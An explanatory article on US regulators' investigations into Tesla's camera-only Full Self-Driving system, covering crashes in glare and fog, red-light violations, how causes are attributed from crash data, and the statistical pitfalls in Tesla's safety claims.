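Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal worse, and that people also drive with eyes and neural networks. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes his argument and objects that fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar. When Tesla began dropping radar, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when camera visibility is poor.

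In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. By then it covered nine crashes, including the fatal one, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD.

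NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

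Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to react. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

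A detector of this kind has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one minute of driving out of 10,000. A detector that catches 99% of those minutes but also triggers in 1% of clear ones gives about 100 false alarms for every real one. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to ten but catch only 80% of the bad minutes, leaving drivers without a warning in 20% of them instead of 1%.

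Tesla had reason to reduce false alarms because drivers had complained that their cars slowed suddenly by 10 to 20 miles per hour with nothing ahead, a fault known as phantom braking. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* reports that complaints rose after Tesla switched to cameras alone, but also after a recall publicised the problem, so the timing doesn't prove that removing radar caused the increase. After software updates, complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 before NHTSA closed its phantom braking investigation. In its July 2026 letter, the agency asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility also made the system miss more real hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

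A missed vehicle alone isn't enough to tell whether FSD's camera or its network failed. If glare turns a van and everything around it white, no network could find the van in that frame. If a faint outline remains, better training might help. In April 2025, Tesla claimed that a method it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of vision from glare. NHTSA has asked the company to assess, for each crash, whether this method would have improved detection. If so, the sensor probably captured enough information about the object, and later processing lost it.

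The agency also requested papers related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the analysis as still under way. The analysis can end without action or lead to a recall, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

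### Red lights, wrong lanes and rail crossings

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic-law violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning into the wrong side of a road or going straight on from a turn-only lane.

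Some cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove through it. The network may have misread the light, responded to a signal for another lane or started because nearby traffic moved. The reports don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that a car that stops at a red light may still start before it is allowed to. A test that ends once the car has stopped would miss this failure.

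In several incidents, FSD drove through a red light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The repetition suggests that the system handled something about the junction badly, such as its layout, its lights or the stored map. Driver carelessness could explain why nobody intervened, but not why FSD kept making the error. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem at this junction, but a fix there does not show how the system would handle another junction with the same feature.

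By December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from the company and four media reports. Publicity about the investigation could account for some of the increase in complaints. The agency defines the alleged defect to include failures to obey signals and signs at rail crossings, but neither document counts these separately. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the traffic-law investigation but did not report an upgrade.

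The petition in that headline alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, none of which was a crash. At that stage, the agency was only deciding whether to investigate.

### Who or what caused the crash

US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 900 metres in that time. The records can therefore list the system as "engaged" in a crash even if the driver was in control at impact.

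A Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the driver had overridden the driver assistance by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Law360 calls the system Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it Full Self-Driving. Without the pedal data, the crash could easily have been mistaken for a network steering and accelerating into a house. The data can't show what the network would have done if the driver hadn't pressed the accelerator.

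Two fatal crashes in October 2025 are harder to explain. In Florida, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at about 9:25 pm, and a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. In Arizona, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 am, and a pickup truck hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports to NHTSA. Both reports give the car's speed as zero and list driver assistance as "verified engaged". Tesla redacted its account of what happened, the software version and the field for the system's operating area as confidential business information.

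The public details fit several explanations. The network might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a failure of perception. A safety rule might have stopped the car because the driver was asleep or ill and didn't respond to warnings. In that case, the software might have done what its designers intended, although stopping in a traffic lane is dangerous. The driver might also have braked. The details also don't show whether the cars were running FSD or Autopilot.

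Similar reports continued into the autumn of 2026. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash with redacted details, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more. In Fairfield, California, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, though Digital Trends notes that nobody had independently confirmed this.

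NHTSA's letters ask for most of the data needed to separate the possible causes:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| The camera captured too little information | Original video, and a check of whether later software can find the object in it |
| The network missed a visible object or signal | Video alongside a log of what the system detected |
| The network detected it but planned badly | The planned path at each moment |
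| A separate rule or failsafe acted wrongly | Alerts, thresholds and the times when the system switched on or off |
| The driver overrode the system or did not intervene | Pedal, steering and attention records |

Even with these logs, the cause may remain uncertain in an end-to-end system. A log might show that the network detected a red light, but its planned path may have depended on something else, just as the maze agent ignored cheese that its network could locate. To test this, engineers would have to replay the scene with the light changed and see whether the plan changed.

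Since September 2026, some Teslas have been able to switch FSD on by themselves to avoid a collision, which makes the word "engaged" even less informative. Teslarati reports that the car then ignores the accelerator and light braking, and that the driver must steer firmly to regain control. If the manoeuvre fails, the records could list FSD as engaged in a crash that began with a human mistake.

Much of the evidence is not public, so outside researchers can't check the regulators' reasoning. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. The Dutch regulator, which approved FSD in April 2026, sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa.

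### Crash rates and Tesla's safety claims

Nine crashes would be alarming in a million miles of driving through glare and fog, but not in ten billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and with manual driving, which would let the agency calculate overall crash rates. To judge the visibility problem, the agency would also need to know how many of those miles were in poor visibility, and how often people crash in the same conditions without FSD.

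The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office objected that Tesla reportedly received no data from several fatal crashes. Tesla's published safety figures might therefore leave out some of the most serious crashes.

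In late 2025, Tesla claimed about 5.1 million miles between major collisions with FSD on, compared with about 0.7 million for the average US driver. The two groups differ in more than their use of FSD, because the average American car is older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety features. The FSD figure also measures the network and its supervising driver together, since drivers prevent some of the crashes that FSD would otherwise have caused.

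The mix of roads alone can make crash rates differ. Suppose every car, with or without FSD, crashes once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns. If 90% of the miles driven with FSD are on motorways, the FSD rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.3 crashes per million miles. For a comparison group that does 30% of its driving on motorways, the rate is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4, or 3.1. FSD would appear about 2.4 times as safe even though it had no effect on crashes. Separate figures for each type of road reduce this problem, but drivers may still switch FSD off in fog or at difficult junctions, leaving the hardest miles in the manual group. A fairer comparison would use Teslas of the same age, driven by hand on the same roads in the same weather.

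Tesla has also claimed, in a post quoted by NHTSA, that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", because its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is over 200 million miles a day, which gives Tesla many chances to record unusual events. But a recording helps only if it reaches the training set with a good label and the network learns the right response from it. The crashes in glare, fog and dust are evidence against the claim, since NHTSA describes these conditions as relatively common.

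Independent tests with known mileage are much smaller. In 2024, the firm AMCI Testing drove about 1,000 miles with FSD, and its drivers had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. *Tesla FSD gets worse at driving, NHTSA opens new investigation* reports that the car ignored a red light and crossed into oncoming traffic during the test. These results are direct evidence that the 2024 software needed close supervision, but they don't give a crash rate, because nobody knows how many of the interventions prevented a crash. Later versions may do better or worse.

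A test of that size also can't measure fatal crashes. Americans have roughly one road death per 80 million miles. If FSD had the same rate, the chance of seeing no deaths in M million miles would be

e^(−M/80).

This falls to 5% only at about 240 million miles. Even if the roads and drivers were comparable, FSD would have to be driven that far without a death to provide good evidence that it was safer than average. Only a company with a large fleet can collect that much driving data, so outsiders rely on the company's records or on what regulators require it to disclose.

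There is less evidence about other camera-led systems. Neither comma.ai's openpilot trial nor Wayve's 2018 experiment measured crash rates in traffic, so they can't show whether FSD's failures are typical of driving from cameras or specific to Tesla's hardware, training and rules.
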